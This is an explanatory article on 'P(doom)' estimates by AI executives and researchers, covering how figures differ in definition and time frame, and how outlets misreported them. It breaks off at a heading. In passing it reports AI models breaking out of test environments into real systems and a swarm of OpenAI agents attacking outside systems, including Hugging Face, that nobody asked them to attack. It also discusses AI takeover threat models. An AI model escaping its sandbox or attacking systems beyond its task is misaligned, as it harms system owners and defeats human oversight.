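# P(doom) figures stated by AI lab leaders, executives and public officials

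## What a P(doom) figure says, and how it became a public question

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(x) means the probability of x. Interviewers now ask public officials and the heads of AI companies for their estimates. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has answered 25%, and Elon Musk has given figures as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

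These figures are subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief expressed as numbers. An actuary can forecast insurance claims from records of past drivers, but nobody has a record of past civilisations that built superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task). A person who says 10% can therefore only mean that the catastrophe seems about as likely to them as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Two people can study the same evidence and reach 2% and 40% without either making an arithmetic error. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer whose own range is 10% to 20%, calls such estimates a "wild guess".

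The earliest known use of the term is in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the long-term future. The programmer Tim Tyler asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He meant the end of the world from any cause, and he suspected that forecasters of doom were after attention, an early form of the charge that such warnings are marketing. By late 2021 AI safety researchers were using the term among themselves for the danger from AI. It reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and other senior scientists began to warn the public.

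### What a figure leaves open

Two P(doom) figures are comparable only if both speakers specify what counts as doom, by when, on what assumptions, and whether the estimate already accounts for efforts to reduce the risk, and few speakers specify all four. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) listed four readings of the term that could have "wildly different probabilities" and estimated that there were about ten more.

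The plainest misunderstandings arise because people count different outcomes as doom. Some count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. A reader replying to King's essay illustrated this with an invented conversation. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%. Bob is baffled, because he sees no reason why AI would kill everyone, and says his is 5%. Both expect AI to take power away from humanity, and neither is especially worried about mass death. But only Alice counts the loss of power as doom, so she wrongly concludes that Bob thinks it unlikely.

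A P(doom) figure also depends on its time frame, since a longer window can only raise the number. King contrasted a window of five to ten years with one of 80 to 200 years, and noted that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently sets no end date.

The assumed condition matters more than either. Some speakers estimate the risk for the world as it stands, in which superintelligence may never arrive, while others assume it already exists and give a conditional probability, which is the probability of an outcome if something else happens first. King argued that these are different disputes. A person who thinks today's language models will never lead to human-level AI may give the same 2% as someone who thinks they will but that the result will be easy to control.

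Last, figures differ in whether they allow for human countermeasures. "Thirty per cent if we carry on like this" is a warning that the speaker may hope to make false. An overall forecast has to include the chance that governments or companies change course. The founder of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai was unusually explicit about this in September 2026, when he put the chance of extinction by 2100 under 1% because he expects humanity to keep finding ways to intervene. Someone who shared his view of the technology but left out the interventions could give a much higher number.

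A short formula shows how much turns on the condition:

P(doom) = P(powerful AI is built) × P(catastrophe, given that it is built)

Take an invented person who believes that there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 90% chance within the century. If it comes, she thinks, there is a 50% chance that humanity soon loses control for good, and half of those cases end in extinction. Her beliefs stay fixed while the question changes:

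| Question put to her | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI drive humanity extinct within ten years? | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 5% |
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe within ten years? | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Will it do so this century? | 0.9 × 0.5 | 45% |
| Will it do so if someone builds superintelligence? | 0.5 | 50% |

A newspaper could print her 10% beside her 50% as the views of an optimist and a pessimist.

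### How Yoshua Bengio arrived at 20%

People who state a P(doom) figure seldom explain how they reached it. A partial exception is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited scientists in the field. In July 2023 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported his figure along with two of the beliefs behind it. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI itself, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, but Bengio's answer was "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

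The likeliest explanation is a missing factor. ABC presented the two beliefs as some of his inputs and did not claim that they were all of them. On his own website Bengio set out a longer calculation, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, as a poll for experts to fill in. In words, it runs:

P(catastrophe) = P(superhuman AI within ten years) × P(someone misuses it or lets it loose) × P(existing defences fail)

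He builds the middle term from two probabilities. One, p, is the chance that somebody deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal. The other, q, is the chance that somebody's instructions leave it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, pursuing goals its users did not intend. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If p and q are both 0.3, that gives 0.51, in line with Bengio's "greater than 50 per cent". Multiplying this by the 50% chance that the AI arrives gives 25.5%. If existing defences have a one-in-five chance of holding, the last factor is 0.8 and the result is 20.4%.

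The 0.3s and the 0.8 are invented to fit Bengio's figure, and he may have been rounding down in conversation. Lowering all three factors in this reconstruction by ten percentage points reduces the result to about 11%, while raising them by ten points increases it to about 33%. Multiplying (1 − p) by (1 − q) is correct only if the two dangers are independent. If the same carelessness produces both, they overlap, and with complete overlap the middle term drops from 0.51 to 0.3 and the total to 12%. Bengio did not claim to know the inputs, and recommended averaging the product over a range of values, for example from a poll of experts.

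Bengio's definitions also make his figure hard to compare with anyone else's. In the FAQ, catastrophe includes severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as mass death, so if he was using the same definition with ABC, his 20% was not a probability of extinction. The ten years refer to when people will know how to build the AI, not when the catastrophe would happen. Every step assumes "no structural and relevant regulatory change", so the product of the probabilities accounts for existing defences but not for new laws passed in response to the danger. He added that restricting access to such systems by a factor of a thousand would reduce the overall probability by almost as much.

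### The posts of 8 September 2026

For three years after that, P(doom) remained mostly a matter for specialists and the journalists who covered them. That changed with an exchange of posts on the social network X. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence that could improve itself. He gave no probability, but he wrote that those developing the technology "earnestly believe" that every human could die from it before the decade ends.

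Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In his account, researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not be making that decision alone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he offered no documents, no specific incidents and no proposal that a regulator could act on.

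The number came from Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who was staying at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also carried a post by Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, who wrote that concern tended to rise with seniority. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

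Hubinger also described the risk from existing models as "low", GDN Online reported. He worried that the technology might soon develop and improve itself, but did not explain how people would die. His figure is fairly precise for a P(doom) estimate, since it refers to the death of every human being by around September 2036. He named no condition, so the figure presumably already accounts for the chance that superintelligence never arrives. It is unclear how far he was counting on somebody to find the missing plan. The estimate was his own, not a company forecast.

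Within two days, some news outlets had merged the two men's statements. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's probability to Coxon, who had not stated it, and added a deadline Hubinger had not set. Chen's summary further down credited Hubinger and gave the time frame as "within the next decade". The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the text. Axios opened its report with a warning that AI could destroy humanity "this decade". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept the ten years, but her summary dropped "more than" and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's sentence does not contain. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has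 over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gave the correct time frame.

Misreporting "the next decade" as "by 2030" roughly doubles the risk that Hubinger described. If the danger were spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance for the whole period would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. That chance would be lower if the danger comes mainly from systems that do not exist yet. A 10% chance by the end of 2030, continued at the same rate, would come to about 22% over the decade.

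### Why the number sounded different outside

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the Wednesday, when he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Forlini counted over 150 million on the Thursday. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's very similar post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first 48 hours. One person can account for several views, but the gap is far too wide for repeat views to explain.

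The argument had hardly changed since Leike, but its audience had grown. PBS reported that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, which gave the public a concrete case of AI out of control. Lichtenberg attributes the growth more to the backlash against data centres, which had turned into majority opposition early in 2026. He also raises the possibility of a cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the size of the audience is not evidence for Hubinger's 10%.

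Nobody inside the laboratories would have found the figure startling. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that argues for shutting the field down, complains of insiders "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties". King had observed that a high figure signalled membership of the group, and that most people find explicit probabilities strange and tend to reject an odd number along with an odd claim. Axios explained that a researcher can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders heard the figure as a safety report, and Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company did not know how to make it safe.

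The comparison is unfair in one respect, because engineers can test aircraft and count the failures, and Hubinger had no such data. But uncertainty about a 10% estimate does not make it smaller. Someone torn evenly between 1% and 19% should still act on 10%, and no regulator would license an aircraft with that risk. Hubinger's phrase "really do earnestly" also makes it hard to treat the figure as a thought experiment. The computer scientist Cal Newport believed Hubinger meant it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent at all, but he was furious that a company's employees would announce such odds and then keep building.

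## Lab leaders and board members who have given a number

Hubinger leads a research team. His chief executive had been giving figures of 10% or more since 2023. Two months after Hubinger's post, a member of OpenAI's board gave about the same figure as Hubinger, but for one year instead of ten. The table lists such statements by date.

| Speaker | Post at the time | Date | Setting | Figure | Outcome meant | Time frame |
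|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Co-founder, DeepMind | 2011 | Written interview on LessWrong | 5% to 50% | Human extinction | Within about a year of human-level AI |
| Paul Christiano | Head, Alignment Research Center | 27 April 2023 | Own essay | 46% | Irreversibly damaged future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| Emmett Shear | Former chief executive, Twitch | Mid-2023 | Logan Bartlett's podcast | 5% to 50% | Extinction or worse | None |
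| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, OpenAI | By July 2023 | Press report | 10% to 90% | Undefined | None |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | July 2023 | Magazine interview | 10% or 20% | AI "will go wrong" | None |
| Dario Amodei | Same | October 2023 | Logan Bartlett's podcast | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI, Tesla and SpaceX | March 2024 | Abundance Summit, California | 10% to 20% | End of humanity | None |
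| Elon Musk | Same | October 2024 | Investment conference, Riyadh | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| Elon Musk | Same | February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% | Annihilation | None |
| Elon Musk | Same | March 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | 10% to 20% | Robots annihilate humanity | Five to ten years |
| Benjamin Mann | Co-founder, Anthropic | July 2025 | Lenny's Podcast | 0% to 10% | Existential or extremely bad outcome | None |
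| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 17 September 2025 | Axios summit, Washington | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Paul Christiano | New board member, OpenAI Foundation | 9 September 2026 | Own statement | 4%; 15% | Irreversible loss of control | One year; three years |
| Paul Christiano | Board member, OpenAI Foundation | 10 November 2026 | Hinton Lecture, Toronto | "Coin flip" | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | None |
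| Paul Christiano | Same | Same | Same | 20% | Normal life ends | One year |
| Paul Christiano | Same | 16 November 2026 | Podcast interview | About 10% | AI takeover | One year |

### Dario Amodei

In a July 2023 interview reported by Fortune (2023), Amodei guessed that things would go really well with AI but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. He also advised people not to "freak out" about existential risk, because it lay at the far end of AI's exponential progress and would not arrive tomorrow.

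Amodei gave his better-known range that October on the podcast of the venture capitalist Logan Bartlett. He put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. The range combined the risks of the model itself failing, of people, organisations or nations misusing it, and of AI setting off conflict between them. He put the chance that the technology arrives and everything goes fine at the remaining 75% to 90%.

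At the Axios summit on 17 September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his P(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which excludes mixed results such as a rich world with mass unemployment.

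News outlets interpreted the 25% differently. Axios defined P(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described a "society-ending disaster", while Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the number to job losses and security risks.

Unless Amodei has changed his definition since 2023, his 25% covers extinction, collapse and catastrophic war, but not ordinary unemployment or a contained cyberattack. His 2023 range explicitly included misuse by nations and conflict between them, provided the damage was on the scale of civilisation. Job losses alone cannot count, because his main forecast, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of January 2026, is that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If that counted as things going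 really badly, his figure would have to be far above 25%. The description in a 2025 *Behind the Curtain* column was therefore too narrow when it cited his 10–25% and Musk's figure as the odds that AI "wipes away our species".

In a 2026 interview he went back from 25% to his earlier range of 10–25%, this time for the collapse of civilisation. He argued that Anthropic's work lowers the probability but cannot guarantee safety.

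In September 2026 Amodei changed his policy but apparently kept the same P(doom). Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow down the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Events can prove this warning wrong because, unlike his P(doom), it specifies how the harm would happen, by when,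 and how much damage it would do.

The next day CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* carried his "Sunday Morning" interview, in which he called the rate of progress a "warning sign" and said "We need to slow down." In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) quoted him telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but pointed out that they agreed on the danger and not on the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

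In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he had never accepted that building AI was like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that people can make it very small with the right choices. The 25% could still be an average over good and bad choices, but he has never said what the figure would be for either.

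### Elon Musk

Musk has kept to roughly the same number while changing what it refers to. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he said there was some chance that AI would end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%, so the two men's estimates are not independent. In Riyadh that October, he gave 10% to 20% as the chance that AI "goes bad", which is vaguer. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance of annihilation at 20% and the chance of a good outcome at 80%.

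Musk gave the most specific version the following month on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast. When Cruz asked about killer robots annihilating humanity, Musk put the chance at 20%, or maybe 10%, and when asked for a time frame, he said five to ten years. Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than the one he made at the Abundance Summit, because it puts the same probability within a decade, but he probably did not intend the difference. Three of his four statements concern the destruction of humanity, so the fairest reading of his figure is as the probability of that outcome.

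In July 2025, after releasing the model Grok 4, Musk said that AI would most likely be good. He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, and that in that case he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. He gave no new percentage. The remark explains how he can quote a P(doom) of one in five and keep building AI, because he no longer treats those odds as a reason to hold back.

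### Paul Christiano

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT, while leading alignment research at OpenAI. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked for the US government before joining OpenAI's board. His estimate has the most detailed breakdown in the table.

His essay "My views on 'doom'" of April 2023 answers three separate questions. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, of which 15% was for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that AI builds. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. In 11 of those 20 percentage points the cause is a takeover, and in the other nine it is something else, such as a more destructive war. For humanity irreversibly damaging its future in the same ten years, he gave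 46%:

P(damaged future) = 22% (takeover) + 9% (mass death without a takeover) + 15% (other permanent damage)

The last 15% includes outcomes such as a lasting dystopia. Christiano expected most people to die in only about half of all takeovers (11 points out of 22). The essay gives no probability of human extinction, since "most humans die" is a weaker condition. The Independent nevertheless reported on 3 May 2023 that the "ChatGPT creator" saw a 50% chance of AI ending in doom, and lists still give 50% as his figure. He had warned in the essay that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new.

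More than three years later, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. The 15% happens to match his 2023 figure for humans building AI that takes over, but that figure had no deadline, while the 2026 one covers only the period to September 2029.

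Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as having long believed that AI would develop relatively gradually and be made safe. The part about gradual development is fair, but the part about safety is hard to reconcile with his 2023 view that the chance of an AI takeover was about one in six, or slightly higher.

The figures that drew the most attention came from his Hinton Lecture in Toronto on 10 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quoted him as telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death "for most people in this room". The claim covers the rest of their lives, and it could be true even if the risk were below 50%. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there, so an AI accident would only have to be somewhat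 more likely than that.

He gave two more numbers in the lecture, and each came with a condition or a definition that matters:

- The "coin flip" was the chance of an AI takeover if developers build AI as quickly as they can, in the easiest way they can. He put no date on it.
- The "maybe 20 percent" was the chance that within a year AI misalignment stops people from going about life normally, because they are "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage.

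Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quoted both sentences accurately but opened his article by suggesting that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so. Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless path. Wilkins also wrote that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death in a matter of months, but the sentence he quoted doesn't include that timeframe.

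Six days after the lecture, Christiano said the chance of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He gave the estimate in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. The 20% and the 10% need not conflict, because collateral damage can ruin normal life without AI taking control, but he did not say how much of the difference such damage explains.

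Christiano also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Multiplying one third by one half gives about 17%, which fits "significantly more than" 10% for the full-speed case. This calculation is a reconstruction, and several approaches used together might do better than any one of them. Still, the figures suggest that the coin flip describes what happens once superintelligence exists, since an even chance of takeover within a year would be higher than his probability that superintelligence exists by then.

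The OpenAI board member's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover in the next year had risen from 4% in September to about 10%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results are evidence that capabilities are advancing fast, but they bear less directly on whether the systems would seize power.

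### Legg, Shear, Leike and Mann

Legg's 5–50% is by far the oldest figure in the table. It comes from a 2011 interview on LessWrong, when DeepMind was about a year old, but one public list of P(doom) estimates dates it to 23 May 2025. A reader of that list would think that one of Google's most senior AI scientists had reached this view after seeing ChatGPT. The interviewer asked about human extinction as a result of badly made AI. Legg replied that much depended on definitions, since extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he did not know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

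The same list has other dating problems. It dates Mann's figure to the day an editor looked up the video, a harmless error of two days. It dates Amodei's 10–25% to the day of the Axios summit, where he said 25%, but he had given the range two years earlier. Musk's entry has no date, although he was talking about different outcomes on different occasions.

Job titles can mislead as much as dates, because some people gave their figure before they held the job listed beside it. Shear gave his 5–50% in mid-2023, when he had left the streaming company Twitch and ran no AI laboratory. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and made Shear interim chief executive, a post he held for about three days. Leike now works at Anthropic and is listed that way, but he led alignment research at OpenAI when his figure was published. His 10–90% rules out only near-certainty in either direction and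 is best understood as a refusal to be confident.

Mann gave the lowest range of the seven. On Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, he put the chance of an existential or extremely bad outcome between 0% and 10%, and argued that the problem was still worth working on because so few people were working on it. His range barely overlaps with Amodei's, although both co-founded Anthropic and have access to the same research.

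### The charge that high figures are marketing

Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because it came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. On the marketing view, a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. A related suspicion is that warnings lead to regulation tailored to the companies that gave them. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to its own advantage.

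The dates count against the simplest form of the charge. Legg spoke 15 years before the offering. Christiano published his 46% as the head of a nonprofit. Amodei was quoting 10% or 20% in July 2023, and he says in a transcript from The Singju Post that Anthropic's revenue went from zero to $100 million that year. But companies also have chances to impress investors before a stock market listing. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported in late September 2023 that Anthropic had just received billions from Amazon and Google, and Amodei gave his 10–25% the following month. Musk gave his Riyadh figure at an investment conference while xAI was raising money.

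Later figures are better evidence of whether Amodei chose his number for its effect on investors. Anthropic's revenue grew fortyfold, passing $4 billion by mid-2025, but his range stayed the same, which would be odd if he were choosing it to influence them. Mann, a co-founder, told a large podcast audience 0% to 10% two months before Amodei said 25%. That would be even odder if the company were using extinction risk as marketing, since the two would presumably have agreed on what to say.

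Some people have also risked or given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts his own P(doom) at 70% to 80%, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024 and so risked losing millions of dollars in equity, according to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. Their sacrifices are good evidence that they were sincere and that alarm inside the companies is real, but neither man ran a laboratory. The evidence that executives are sincere is weaker. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In 2026 it withheld its Mythos model from public release because of the model's hacking abilities, although he said a release would have helped the business. A cynic could respond that withholding a model as too dangerous also brings the company excellent publicity.

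Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, it is very hard for anyone to impose restraints on AI, and he expects industry leaders to be tempted to play down the risks. Companies can have incentives both to exaggerate risks and to play them down, because a vague danger in a future model may attract investors, while a specific defect in the current one will put off customers.

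The political communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a criticism that is stronger because it does not depend on anyone lying. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but judges that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public" and each of his proposals for slowing the industry would benefit Anthropic. The replies about dates and lost shares do not answer this criticism, because they show that the figures are probably honest, while Karpf objects to how Amodei acts after giving a figure of 25%. Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company, as Amodei had promised, but Karpf had already objected that such evaluators have little power without government backing.

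Wilkins puts a similar objection to Christiano, asking why anyone who believed these odds would not spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". In his statement on joining the board, Christiano answers that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He also told Patel that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which Constantin reports could take six to 12 months. He admitted that few people share this view.

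## Lab leaders who decline to give a number, or put it near zero

Sam Altman has talked about AI and the end of the world since before he co-founded OpenAI, but has not given a probability. The heads of Google and Google DeepMind have also discussed the risk without giving a number. A prominent scientist and a prominent investor put the probability of such a catastrophe at or near zero.

| Speaker | Post at the time | Date | Setting | Answer |
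|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Head, Y Combinator | June 2015 | Airbnb's Open Air conference | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | January 2023 | Interview | The bad case is "lights-out for all of us" |
| Sam Altman | Same | 1 October 2025 | *MD Meets* video interview | "Big enough to take seriously" |
| Sam Altman | Same | 30 July 2026 | Capitol Hill, to a reporter | "Very low"; no number or range |
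| Sam Altman | Same | 11 September 2026 | Fortune interview | A 10% risk by the end of the decade is unacceptable |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Podcast | Above zero; worth careful research |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | June 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | Underlying risk "pretty high", but he is optimistic |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | By April 2024 | Press report | Under 0.01% |
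| Yann LeCun | Founder, AMI Labs | September 2026 | Press report | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | By March 2024 | Magazine article | 0% |

### Sam Altman

Altman made his best-known remark on stage in 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He said that AI would "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world, and added that in the meantime "there'll be great companies" (Weinberger, 2015, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*). Taken literally, "probably most likely" means a P(doom) above 50%. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged the line to be at least partly a joke, and Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* argues that it was never a forecast. That seems right, but his worry was real. In the same interview,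 Altman said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. A blog post he wrote that year, reproduced in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, explains why machine intelligence is "something we should be afraid of".

Fortune reported that by January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Altman was describing the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" (Meyer, 2023). Amodei and Hassabis signed it too, according to Capital Brief. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. Fast Company Middle East quoted Altman asking, at a Bloomberg conference in the GPT-4 period, how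 sure anyone could be that GPT-9 would be as harmless as GPT-4, given how badly people judge exponential growth.

In October 2025 Sam Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously". That month he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

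On 30 July 2026, a reporter stopped OpenAI's Sam Altman on Capitol Hill and asked for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman answered "very low" and would not give even a range. He said anyone willing to name an exact figure must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was already public, so he knew about it when he answered.

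Six weeks later, in the week of Coxon's resignation, Fortune's editor-in-chief interviewed Altman. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) summarised him as saying that no gamble with humanity is OK and that he would defy his investors if he had to stop development. In her longer account, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026), Altman said that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade was unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and never would. He called the Hugging Face attack the company's "biggest single redirection" in its safeguards and policy.

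Most of these statements are consistent. A very low risk can still be worth taking seriously when eight billion lives depend on it. A 0.1% chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths. The 2015 line contradicts "very low" only if it was a forecast. "No gamble with humanity" is harder to reconcile with the other statements, because anyone who thinks the risk is above zero and keeps building is gambling to some extent. Those words are Shontell's paraphrase, and the 10% version fits the rest more easily. In early October, Altman again distinguished between degrees of harm, saying that the world must accept some "bad things" from AI but not "catastrophic risks", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*.

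His July answer also covered only extinction, because that was all the reporter had asked about. In a September post on X, Altman named two ways that AI could go "very badly", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. One was humans losing control. The other was a single person, company or country using AI to gain enormous power, which would leave people alive under what he called an "extremely dystopian" order. Christiano counted a lasting dystopia towards his 46%. Altman has given no odds for one, so his P(doom) in that wider sense could be well above "very low".

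### Demis Hassabis and Sundar Pichai

Hassabis declined to give a number in February 2024, saying the risk was above zero and worth researching very carefully. He declined again on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, saying a number would suggest precision nobody has, though he thought the risk was probably not negligible.

Pichai had been on the same podcast the month before. "I'm optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios," he told Fridman, but "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He expected that the higher the risk rose, the more likely humanity would be to rally and prevent a catastrophe, according to Axios' *What if they're right?*. This gives his answer a structure that most of the numbers lack:

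P(doom) = underlying risk × P(humanity fails to rally)

If, to use invented numbers, the underlying risk were 40% and humanity failed to rally one time in ten, the overall risk would be 4%. This shows how Pichai can call the risk "pretty high" and still call himself an optimist. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that humanity will probably rally. People respond to danger they can see, so the argument works best if AI causes frightening but survivable accidents first, and much less well if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

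Lists of P(doom) estimates don't capture answers like these well. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Altman as ">0%" in its table of estimates, and the public list that misdates Legg's figure uses the same entry for both Altman and Hassabis. But every number in the previous section is above 0%, as are LeCun's "under 0.01%" and the 99.99% given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, so the entry distinguishes the two men only from Andreessen. It omits Altman's "very low", which would separate him from Amodei, and Hassabis's view that the problem deserves careful research. The public list also includes Fridman's own 10% from his conversation with Pichai but leaves out Pichai, who ran the company building the technology.

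### Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen

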